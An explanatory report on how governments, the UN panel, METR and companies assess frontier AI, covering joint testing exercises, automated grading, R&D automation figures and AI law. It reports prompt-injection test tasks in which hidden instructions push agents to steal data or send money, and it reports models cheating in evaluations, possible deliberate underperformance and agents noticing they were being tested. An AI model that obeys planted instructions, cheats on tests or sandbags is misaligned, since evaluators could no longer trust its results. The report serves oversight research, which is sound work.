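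One case shows why publication would help. In a section on open models, the members describe Qwen, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba, as "highly competitive." One of the 40 members, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba's cloud computing business. The praise is reasonable, since Chinese open-weight models are among the best, and nothing suggests that Wang influenced the passage. But readers cannot learn of his connection to Alibaba from the report.

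Tucker and colleagues compare how other scientific bodies handle conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, keeps individual declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. The AI panel's confidentiality is therefore not unusual, but the panel has not described a similar review committee. Ressa told the Assembly that members disclose conflicts continuously, that few people can see their documents, and that members discuss any suspected undue influence openly among themselves.

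The Panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. The report does not give amounts or conditions, or distinguish money from in-kind support. Tech Policy Press, the website that published the critique, has also received Omidyar money, which it disclosed at the end of the article.

The critics are less convincing when they claim that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms of existing systems, because large parts of the report concern deepfakes, surveillance, children's safety, neglected languages and the gap between rich and poor countries. They have a better case when they ask the Panel to explain how it chose and ranked its topics.

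### Approval from Shanghai

Two days before the Swedish critique, Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) took almost the opposite view of the consensus. It described the quick agreement among experts from so many countries as the main achievement of the panel's report, and as moving AI governance from a competition of opinions to a consensus based on evidence.

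The Fudan commentators also praised the report for putting developing countries at the centre, which is hard to reconcile with the critics' complaint that it favours the concerns of frontier AI researchers. Both groups noted that rich countries and a foundation had paid for the report. The Fudan commentators accepted this as realistic, provided that the donors share technical capacity and do not merely set the agenda. They thought the Panel had too little time and too little data on several subjects, and they wanted more testing by independent third parties.

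Fudan's commentary repeats the findings on capabilities without disputing them. This is weak evidence, from a single university, that the Panel can give readers in China and elsewhere a shared description of AI. The findings may also have been easy to accept because they were general and had already appeared elsewhere. Fudan was most interested in the parts about access, languages and Chinese open models.

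Several governments also looked to the Panel for recommendations. At the June briefing, China hoped for "practical, effective, and actionable" ones, and the group of developing countries asked whether there would be any. Bengio replied that the Panel does not make recommendations, because doing so would quickly politicise it. India and Russia wanted the Panel to stay strictly within its mandate, and the United States did not speak.

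### How climate scientists state their confidence

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. This takes days of negotiation at the end of a process lasting years, but afterwards a government can't easily deny what it has approved. The AI panel's reports don't go through this approval. The panel could therefore publish within four months of its first meeting, but the 117 countries that voted for its membership did not commit themselves to its findings.

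Line-by-line approval would work badly for AI because a state could delay a sentence about what models can do until it was no longer true. Such approval would also give the United States, which voted against the Panel, a chance to block findings about American models.

The IPCC's vocabulary for uncertainty would be easier to borrow. The IPCC uses fixed terms for probability, in which "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. It also rates its confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, by separately considering how much good, consistent evidence there is and how far experts agree.

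"Common Ground" reported a shared expectation about scientific discovery that proved wrong within a year. Agreement was high, but the evidence was thin. Rating the two separately would have given readers some warning.

The table shows how three of the Panel's statements might have looked in July 2026 with such ratings. The ratings are illustrative, and 40 experts might well choose others.

| The Panel's statement | A version with confidence ratings |
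|---|---|
| Progress "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating" | Models have kept improving on tasks with checkable answers (high confidence), and faster since 2024 (medium confidence). Progress has also sped up on other kinds of work (low confidence). |
| If the trend continues, agents will "soon" do programming tasks that take people days or weeks | Agents will likely complete week-long programming tasks by mid-2027 if the tasks have clear instructions and automatic checks. The evidence for messier projects is limited. |
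| The field is advancing towards "self-improving systems" | Companies are using AI to help build AI (high confidence). Experts disagree about whether this will lead to systems that improve themselves without people. |

The second version turned out to be too cautious, since METR found in November that GPT-6 Astra could complete software tasks lasting about a working week. Unlike "soon", which could never have been wrong, it gives a date and a probability, so anyone can see the error. Tucker and colleagues also recommend calibrated terms of this kind.

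### Keeping assessment apart from rules

The UN also has an older scientific body, the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). The General Assembly created it in 1955, during the Cold War, with both the United States and the Soviet Union among its members. UNSCEAR assesses how much radiation people receive and how it affects them, but it doesn't set limits. A separate expert body recommends limits, the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes safety standards, and governments make the law. A country can therefore accept UNSCEAR's estimate of a risk while arguing that a proposed limit is too strict.

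The AI panel has a similar arrangement on paper, in which it supplies evidence and the Global Dialogue discusses what to do. In practice the two are much closer, because one resolution created both, the Panel's annual report is timed for the Dialogue, and no other body stands between them. The Panel could separate itself more from the Dialogue by leaving out passages such as the one recommending a UN platform. That would probably not win over the United States, but it would remove one reason for US suspicion.

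UNSCEAR's slow pace would not work for a panel on AI. UNSCEAR can spend years on a report because a given dose of radiation affects the body the same way it did in 1955. If a study of AI models took that long, developers would have replaced the models by the time it was published.

### Recording dissent quickly

Researchers at Oxford have proposed handling disagreement with two-thirds votes and footnotes for dissent. On a panel of 40, 27 members could then adopt a disputed passage over the objections of the other 13, who could explain their disagreement in a footnote.

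Both devices would save time and make the report more informative. Members who can put an objection in a footnote have less reason to keep negotiating until the sentence is too vague for anyone to object to. On a fast-moving subject, footnotes also let readers see later who was right. If five members had written in July that the Panel was underestimating mathematical AI, readers would have taken those five more seriously by September.

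Members who dissent by name risk punishment under some governments, and any member could come under pressure to object to a finding their government disliked. Publishing the number of dissenters and their reasons, but not their names, would reduce these risks and still be much better than reporting only "broad consensus".

The Panel can also publish short thematic briefs between its annual reports. In June the European Union suggested nine subjects, the first of which was recent developments in AI. In its report, the Panel plans briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work, and lists space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets as possible subjects. The list is open-ended, but it does not include AI's capabilities, the subject on which the report will go out of date fastest. Until the next Dialogue, due in May 2027, the Panel's main ways of telling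 governments that its July description is out of date are these briefs and up to two briefings a year to the General Assembly.

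## What did governments learn by testing the same models together?

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel assess evidence that other people produced. Nine countries and the European Union have also tried producing evidence together, in joint exercises where several institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare results. If two institutes report different scores, the most likely reason is that they ran or marked the test differently. These exercises taught governments a good deal about testing, but much less about what the strongest models can do.

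### A network of testing institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Each member takes part through a public body that studies or tests AI, such as UK AISI or the European Commission's AI Office.

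At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), dropping the word "safety". According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, they also changed its mandate, and they now concentrate on how to measure AI.

This focus seems to suit the United States, which has stayed in the network even though it declined to back the second International AI Safety Report and voted against the UN panel's membership. CAISI, the American testing body, hosted the San Diego meeting. In February, CAISI (2026) wrote that the consensus emerging there reflected much of its own work, and that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

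### The three exercises

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, and exam questions in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore |
| Second, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages, plus cybersecurity tasks for Mistral Large | Singapore for all ten languages, with repeats by Japan and Australia in one language each; United Kingdom for cybersecurity |
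| Third, July 2025 | Two unnamed models for data leaks and fraud, two for cybersecurity | Tasks for AI agents | Singapore for leaks and fraud, with variations by France and South Korea; United Kingdom, EU and Australia for cybersecurity |

The institutes chose the pilot's maths and reading benchmarks so they could practise working together. They acknowledged that these benchmarks were probably saturated, and did not expect to learn much about Llama from the pilot.

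In a second, more ambitious exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether two models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, plagiarism or finding private information, and others were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that people judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but they don't identify which model was which. Results were generally slightly worse in other languages than in English. The models were weakest against attempts to trick them, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model responded acceptably only about half the time. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other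 language, by about 8 and 14 percentage points.

The institutes tested agents in the third exercise, which the United States did not join. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on data leaks and fraud, which the institutes ran in nine languages. Some requests were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but while carrying them out the agent would come across a hidden instruction to steal data or send money. A third group was easy to mishandle, such as a request to post a list of tweets when one of them contained a password.

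On average, one model passed 46% of these tasks and the other 23%. The institutes suggested that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots, since scores in the second exercise had been much higher. But an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not work out how to use its tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because they could not carry them out. So the model that passed 23% of the tasks did not necessarily behave dangerously in the other 77%.

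### Six points lost to software

In the pilot, all three institutes gave Llama 3.1 405B the same benchmark of school maths problems, GSM8K. They all showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight. Yet Singapore reported a score of 89.9%, the United Kingdom 94.8% and the United States 96.4%.

Suppose a model responds to a test question with several lines of working and then an answer. A program searches the text for the answer and compares it with the correct one. If the laboratory has set the maximum length too low, the text stops before the model reaches its answer. If the program looks for the answer in the wrong place, it marks a correct response as wrong. For example, a program that always takes the last number would read "She has 18 eggs left, enough for 3 days" as 3, even if the question asked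 for the number of eggs.

The institutes exchanged their code and output records, and read the model's responses together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the differences came from the limit on length and the way the software extracted answers. After the institutes corrected both, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, almost the same as the American one. The model's error rate on Singapore's test fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of its apparent mistakes had been faults in the test.

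The British score was still 1.6 points below the American one, slightly more than the stated margins of error would explain. The British institute seems to have used different worked examples, which may account for the rest of the gap.

Nobody could have found the cause from the scores alone. If the institutes had published only their first results, readers might have concluded that Singapore had tested a worse version of the model or that one institute was careless. The institutes resolved the question within weeks by sharing their records, but competing companies or rival governments may be less willing to share theirs.

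### Differences that nobody needs to correct

The three institutes' scores also differed on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, though this time nobody had made a mistake.

| Institute | Instructions to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Basic, with no worked examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic, with four worked examples | 77.5 |
| United States | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning and no worked examples | 82.7 |

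The American institute had spent extra time refining its instructions for this benchmark, so its score is closer to the best the model can do, while the British score is closer to what a user would get from a simple request. Whether this difference in elicitation effort is a fault depends on the question the institutes wanted to answer. The American institute also changed the instructions and the use of reasoning at the same time, so its result doesn't show which helped more.

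Sampling settings can also affect test results. A model chooses each word, or part of a word, from options with different probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. In the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, Model E did significantly worse at higher temperatures, while Model F hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suggest that this was because Model F could choose only from the 64 most likely options, and its settings also excluded the least likely of these. Model E had no such limits. Two laboratories could therefore both report a temperature of 1.0 but run a model under different conditions. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the results, attributes the drop in performance to Model F, apparently by mistake.

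Testers also need to limit how long agents can work. In the second exercise, the British institute stopped each cybersecurity attempt after 100 messages. In the third, the limit was 2.5 million tokens, and the institutes tried doubling it. Model E had reached the original limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises. Doubling the limit still hardly improved its score, because it tended to use the extra tokens on approaches that weren't working. Model F usually gave up much earlier.

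This result may not hold for newer models. UK AISI warned in 2025 that more capable models might make better use of a larger budget. In 2026, according to its publications list, it found that raising the limits changed which tasks agents could solve and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. Tests with a limit that was generous for a weak model may therefore underestimate a stronger one.

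Finally, laboratories can count repeated attempts differently. If an agent solves a task in three of ten attempts, one laboratory might give it 30% of the credit and another might count the task as solved. On Intercode, an easier set of 79 cybersecurity tasks, Model F solved 45 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did so on 39. The counting method therefore affects about half the benchmark, so the same model can get very different scores.

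Some testing choices mattered less than the institutes had expected. In the cybersecurity tests, neither changing the agents' instructions nor removing one of their tools had a significant effect. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect, as both models did far worse on Cybench than on Intercode.

### Broken tools and half-translated tasks

An agent can fail because its test environment is broken. Models E and F ran into faults such as missing files on 13–40% of the cybersecurity tasks they failed. UK AISI noted that the agents could still have solved these tasks in other ways, and that better models probably would have. But another laboratory with a working copy of the files might report a higher score for the same model.

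Singapore's tests of leaks and fraud used simulated tools so that agents could not send real money or expose anyone's data. Some of these tools did not work like the real ones. A simulated version of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, did not recognise a common way of searching for a user's work, so the search failed when agents tried it. Unrealistic tools may also have helped agents recognise that they were being tested. In the English-language tests, the institutes found at least seven cases where an agent seemed aware that it was in a simulation.

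Translation caused further failures because the institutes had to translate both the tasks and parts of the software. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool's data, the agent could search correctly and find nothing. The institutes checked the translations by hand but could not test every tool in every language. Some of the apparent differences in performance between languages may therefore reflect translation quality rather than the model's ability.

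Even a perfect translation can change what a question tests. In the second exercise, the Canadian institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone violate the copyright on T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. In Canada that copyright expired in 2016, so helping was legal.

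### When people and machines mark differently

Few institutes can have people read thousands of responses every time they test a model, so institutes often use another AI model to grade them. The second exercise tested whether this works. For each language, people marked the responses and compared their marks with the automated ones. The marks differed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages.

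The human and automated graders disagreed most often over responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man, gave his address, and asked whether the hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and recommended getting legal advice. The automated grader accepted this response because it was factual and contained a warning. The human grader rejected it because its detail and tone seemed to encourage the user.

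A reasonable person could agree with either grader. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same response again, and that most languages had few human graders. The 18.9% figure for Japanese therefore measures disagreement, some of which may come from inconsistent human marking.

These disagreements are large compared with the differences between languages that the institutes were trying to measure. Acceptability in every language was within roughly 10–15 points of English. If an automated grader's marks differ from people's on almost a fifth of the responses, and mostly in the same direction, the grader could create or hide a gap of that size. A comparison based on automated marks alone may therefore reflect how well the grader works in each language rather than how acceptable the responses are.

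Automated grading was less reliable for agents, because a grader has to follow a long series of actions. In the third exercise, one grader disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. The graders were usually more lenient than people but were stricter for Mandarin, so a laboratory could not correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

Some of the increase in disagreement may come from better procedures. After the second exercise, the institutes kept the automated marks off the main marking sheet so that they would not influence people. If the marks had influenced people before, the earlier figures would have understated the disagreement.

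France also found a weakness in the instructions to the automated graders. Singapore had asked them to decide whether each task was malicious before judging the agent's behaviour, although the institutes already knew the answer. This extra step could introduce errors, and in one case both graders classified a request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless. The French institute wrote simpler instructions that left the question out.

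### From exercises to a written method

The institutes used what they learned from one exercise in the next. After the pilot, they agreed on instructions for the cybersecurity tests in advance, which made the results quicker to compare, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). But Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked for a published fourth exercise for *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) and found none, and UK AISI's list of publications up to late October 2026 doesn't mention one.

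In 2026 the network turned to writing down good practice. In February it published eight points of consensus, such as stating a test's purpose in advance and reporting uncertainty. These were sensible but general, and members had not agreed on how flexible a standard reporting template should be, as UK AISI acknowledges in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The first detailed guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July.

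This document addresses most of the causes of the earlier discrepancies. Testers should report the sampling settings, the reasoning effort and the company that hosts the model, since the same model may perform differently on different hosts. They should check a sample of automated marks against human ones, start with small trial runs, and keep full records of what the model wrote. They should refine their instructions on one set of questions and report results on another, because instructions that are adjusted repeatedly may only suit the questions they were adjusted on.

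NAAIMES also addresses whether every model should run under the same setup, the question that divided OpenAI and ARC Prize. It recommends that testers always score models the same way, but lets them vary the instructions and settings if they want to measure each model's best performance.

However, the guidance covers only automated tests that use existing benchmarks. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much AI helps people, which together provide much of the evidence on dangerous abilities. The network tested agents a year earlier, but UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists them as a subject for future guidance. In July, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations, a problem that was less prominent in the exercises. Two laboratories may get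 different scores because one looks for cheating more carefully.

The document also doesn't explain how to interpret results. Two governments could follow it exactly, get the same score, and still disagree about whether the model could attack a real company. They would at least be disagreeing about the model's ability and not about a hidden token limit.

The institutes' agreement is also less independent than one might expect from ten members. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running the models in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third one, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Dividing the work this way is efficient, and Kenya's contribution covered risks that others might have missed. But a government that has only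 translated prompts and marked responses cannot confirm that the models were run correctly.

The exercises showed that governments can find out why their results differ and agree on better methods, but the exercises contributed little to a shared baseline for frontier AI. The named models were all open-weight and behind the best closed models of the time. Using open-weight models let every institute run the same model without asking its developer for access. The third exercise included a closed model, but it was identified only as "Model A", so its pass rate can't help anyone judge what a particular frontier model can do. The network also warned that its second set of results did not show whether any system was safe to release.

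### Tests by two governments

Britain and the United States had meanwhile tested a stronger model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They evaluated its abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software, as well as its safeguards, and gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024. This was their first joint evaluation of a model before its release, and they published it in November.

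The two institutes divided the work in their "joint" tests. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes their description of "separate but complementary tests" and notes that they published only the American results for biology. Dividing the work let them test more, but where only one institute had run a test, the other could not confirm the score, and a mistake like the one in Singapore's maths test would have been harder to notice.

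They did this again in December 2024 with OpenAI's o1. According to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), each institute ran its own tests of biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, and they worked together on the methods and interpreting the findings. Both models are now far behind the frontier. UK AISI has since tested several unreleased American models itself, but its list of publications shows no later joint test of one with the Americans.

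The two governments tested together again in July 2026, on Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cybersecurity. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 finished the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview had completed in April, but in only one of ten attempts.

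The joint comparison also found that leading American models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, meaning that they could run code of their choice on the target, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, achieved none. This result is closer to a shared baseline than anything in the network's three exercises, because it compares named models on a defined ability. But it covers one field and has the backing of two allied governments, one of which is home to the companies whose models did best.

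## Who outside the companies can check their strongest models?

Anyone with enough hardware can repeat the British and American tests of Kimi K3 once its weights are public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their best models, and they often use a new model internally before selling it. Outsiders can check such a model only if the company gives them access, and they sometimes need its permission to publish what they find.

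### Three accounts of AI doing AI research

Outsiders find it especially hard to tell how much of the work of building AI the companies have handed over to AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published figures on this in autumn 2026 that at first seem to conflict.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person only supervises. The estimate uses an automation scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works without people. It appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also has data on how staff oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

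IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic applied the scale. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. None of the work reached level 5, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

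OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed unaided 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

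OpenAI had described how it makes such estimates in a September post with the same main title. An AI classifier judged whether each agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome. The hours are estimates of how long a person would have needed.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) covers Google DeepMind's report in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

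A month later, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term broadly, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both statements could be true if AI's help kept progress on a trend that would otherwise have slowed. Google could also have changed its view, or Kavukcuoglu could have been speaking loosely. Outsiders don't have the data to tell which explanation is right.

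| Company | What it counted | Who graded it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of research and development work that AI leads | Claude | 26% in August |
| OpenAI | Share of two-to-four-hour tasks given to agents that they finish unaided | OpenAI, whose September method used an AI classifier | 46% in October |
| Google DeepMind | Growth in the ability of its models | Google, using its own index | No significant speed-up by October |

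These percentages have different denominators. Suppose researchers have 100 tasks, give 20 of them to agents, and the agents finish 10. The success rate is 50%, but AI has done 10% of the work. If the researchers later give agents 60 of 100 tasks and the agents finish 24, the success rate falls to 40% while AI's share rises to 24%. OpenAI's figure could therefore fall in a month when AI did a larger share of its research.

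Google measured research output. Bottlenecks such as a shortage of computing power can keep output on its previous trend even when AI does much more of the work. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own data, noting that its researchers ran a record number of experiments in August but that the company also had far more computing power than in 2025.

Another weakness is that all three companies graded their own results. In the governments' joint tests of agents, AI graders disagreed with people on 15–41% of tasks. Errors that frequent could change either company's percentage a lot, but they would be less likely to produce a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months unless the grader or the method also changed.

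A better comparison may be possible, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each keep a capability index. Anthropic and OpenAI use versions of Epoch's index, and Google has its own. If all three ran an agreed set of benchmarks and published how fast their scores rose, outsiders could at least compare the pace of progress at each company.

### What the government institutes see

Government institutes often test a model before anyone else outside the company. In August 2024, the American institute that became CAISI signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint safety research and feedback to the companies. UK AISI has also tested unreleased models under its own voluntary arrangements.

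Access is voluntary, and companies have not always given it when governments expected. Leading companies accepted the idea of government testing at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, but Politico reported the following April that several had not yet given UK AISI the pre-release access it wanted. Access has improved a lot since then. For example, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview early.

UK AISI published its own results for Mythos Preview, including the limits of its simulated network, so readers can examine them. CAISI's favourable view of Fable 5's safeguards, after the June export controls, reached the public through Anthropic, so readers have to trust the company's summary.

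### When two rivals tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tried another kind of outside check in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its models' usual safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Both published their findings in August.

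Some results were awkward for the company that published them. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall, though GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but gave more wrong answers. A competitor has the skill to find faults and a reason to look for them, so its praise is more credible than a company's praise of its own models.

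The exchange covered only models already available to the public, and it focused on their behavior rather than the limits of their abilities. Each company also used tests it had developed with its own models in mind, which made close comparisons unreliable.

Competitors can also lose access to each other's models if relations worsen. Wired reported in early August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests, but it had no obligation to do so.

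### Reading GPT-5's reasoning

METR tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 to find out whether the model could cause a catastrophe by escaping human control. GPT-5's time horizon of little more than two hours suggested that it could not, but that result would be weak evidence if the model had failed tasks on purpose.

OpenAI let METR see GPT-5's reasoning, which it normally hides from users. METR had another AI system review this text for signs that GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that the review helped METR judge that this was unlikely, and that it also caught many cases in which the model cheated.

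A model's reasoning is good evidence only if training has not taught the model to hide things in it, and only OpenAI knew how it had trained GPT-5. METR wrote an "assurance checklist" of questions about such matters, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in the test results. METR could not verify all the answers. But a specific written assurance leaves a company less room to be evasive than a general statement that its model is safe, and a false one would embarrass the company if an employee exposed it.

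METR did the work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its public report. METR's Lucas Sato later said that the published version left out details of the checklist, some longer extracts of reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of this affected the conclusions. METR gave OpenAI the interim report on 1 August, six days before the model's release, which left OpenAI little time to act on the findings.

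### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Later in 2025, METR (2025) decided to assess whole companies at regular intervals instead of single models at launch. This makes sense if the danger comes from models a company uses internally, which can happen long before launch. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read the models' reasoning. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR published.

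The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to assess its AI research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

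METR found that scores on Anthropic's private capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means that AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

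This estimate is easier to compare with Google's steady index than Anthropic's 26% is, because the estimate and the index both describe the pace of progress. The two companies may really differ, or the difference may come from their private benchmarks. An outside team with the same access to both companies could probably find out which.

The terms were also somewhat better than those for GPT-5. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to tell readers when Anthropic did so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. Readers can therefore give the estimate less weight because of the redactions.

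Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August, Anthropic stated in its public Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

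The public wording was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in use in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

In May, METR (2026) was harsher, concluding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the company's assessment of this risk, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. METR's own trial had shown that programmers can badly misjudge how AI affects their speed. METR can evidently criticise a company that gives it access, but that company decides whether to give it access again.

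People with no special access sometimes find problems too. In spring 2026 Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain in staff productivity from AI about ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took this to mean a gain of about fortyfold, and guessed that about fivefold would be enough. In August Anthropic privately estimated that AI had sped up overall progress by a factor of just under two, which fits Redwood's guess better unless productivity had soared since spring. But Redwood could only argue about whether the numbers were consistent with each other, while METR could examine how they were produced.

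### What the law requires

Until 2025, companies could end almost all of these arrangements without breaking any law. Two laws have since changed this. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, with extra duties for the most capable models. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

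| | EU code of practice, safety chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| What officials receive | The company's safety framework, and a report on each model around the time it goes on sale in the EU | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
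| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside testers | Required, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified tester | Optional, but the company must disclose how far it used them |
| What the public sees | Summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk | The safety framework and a report on each new model, with redactions |
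| Maximum penalty | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Signing the EU code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties apply anyway. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from any of these companies. If those are not enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine these companies began in August 2026.

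SB 53 gives California no comparable power to test models, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report serious dangers. These protections matter because employees can compare a company's public statements with its private data, which most outsiders cannot see.

### How much still depends on goodwill

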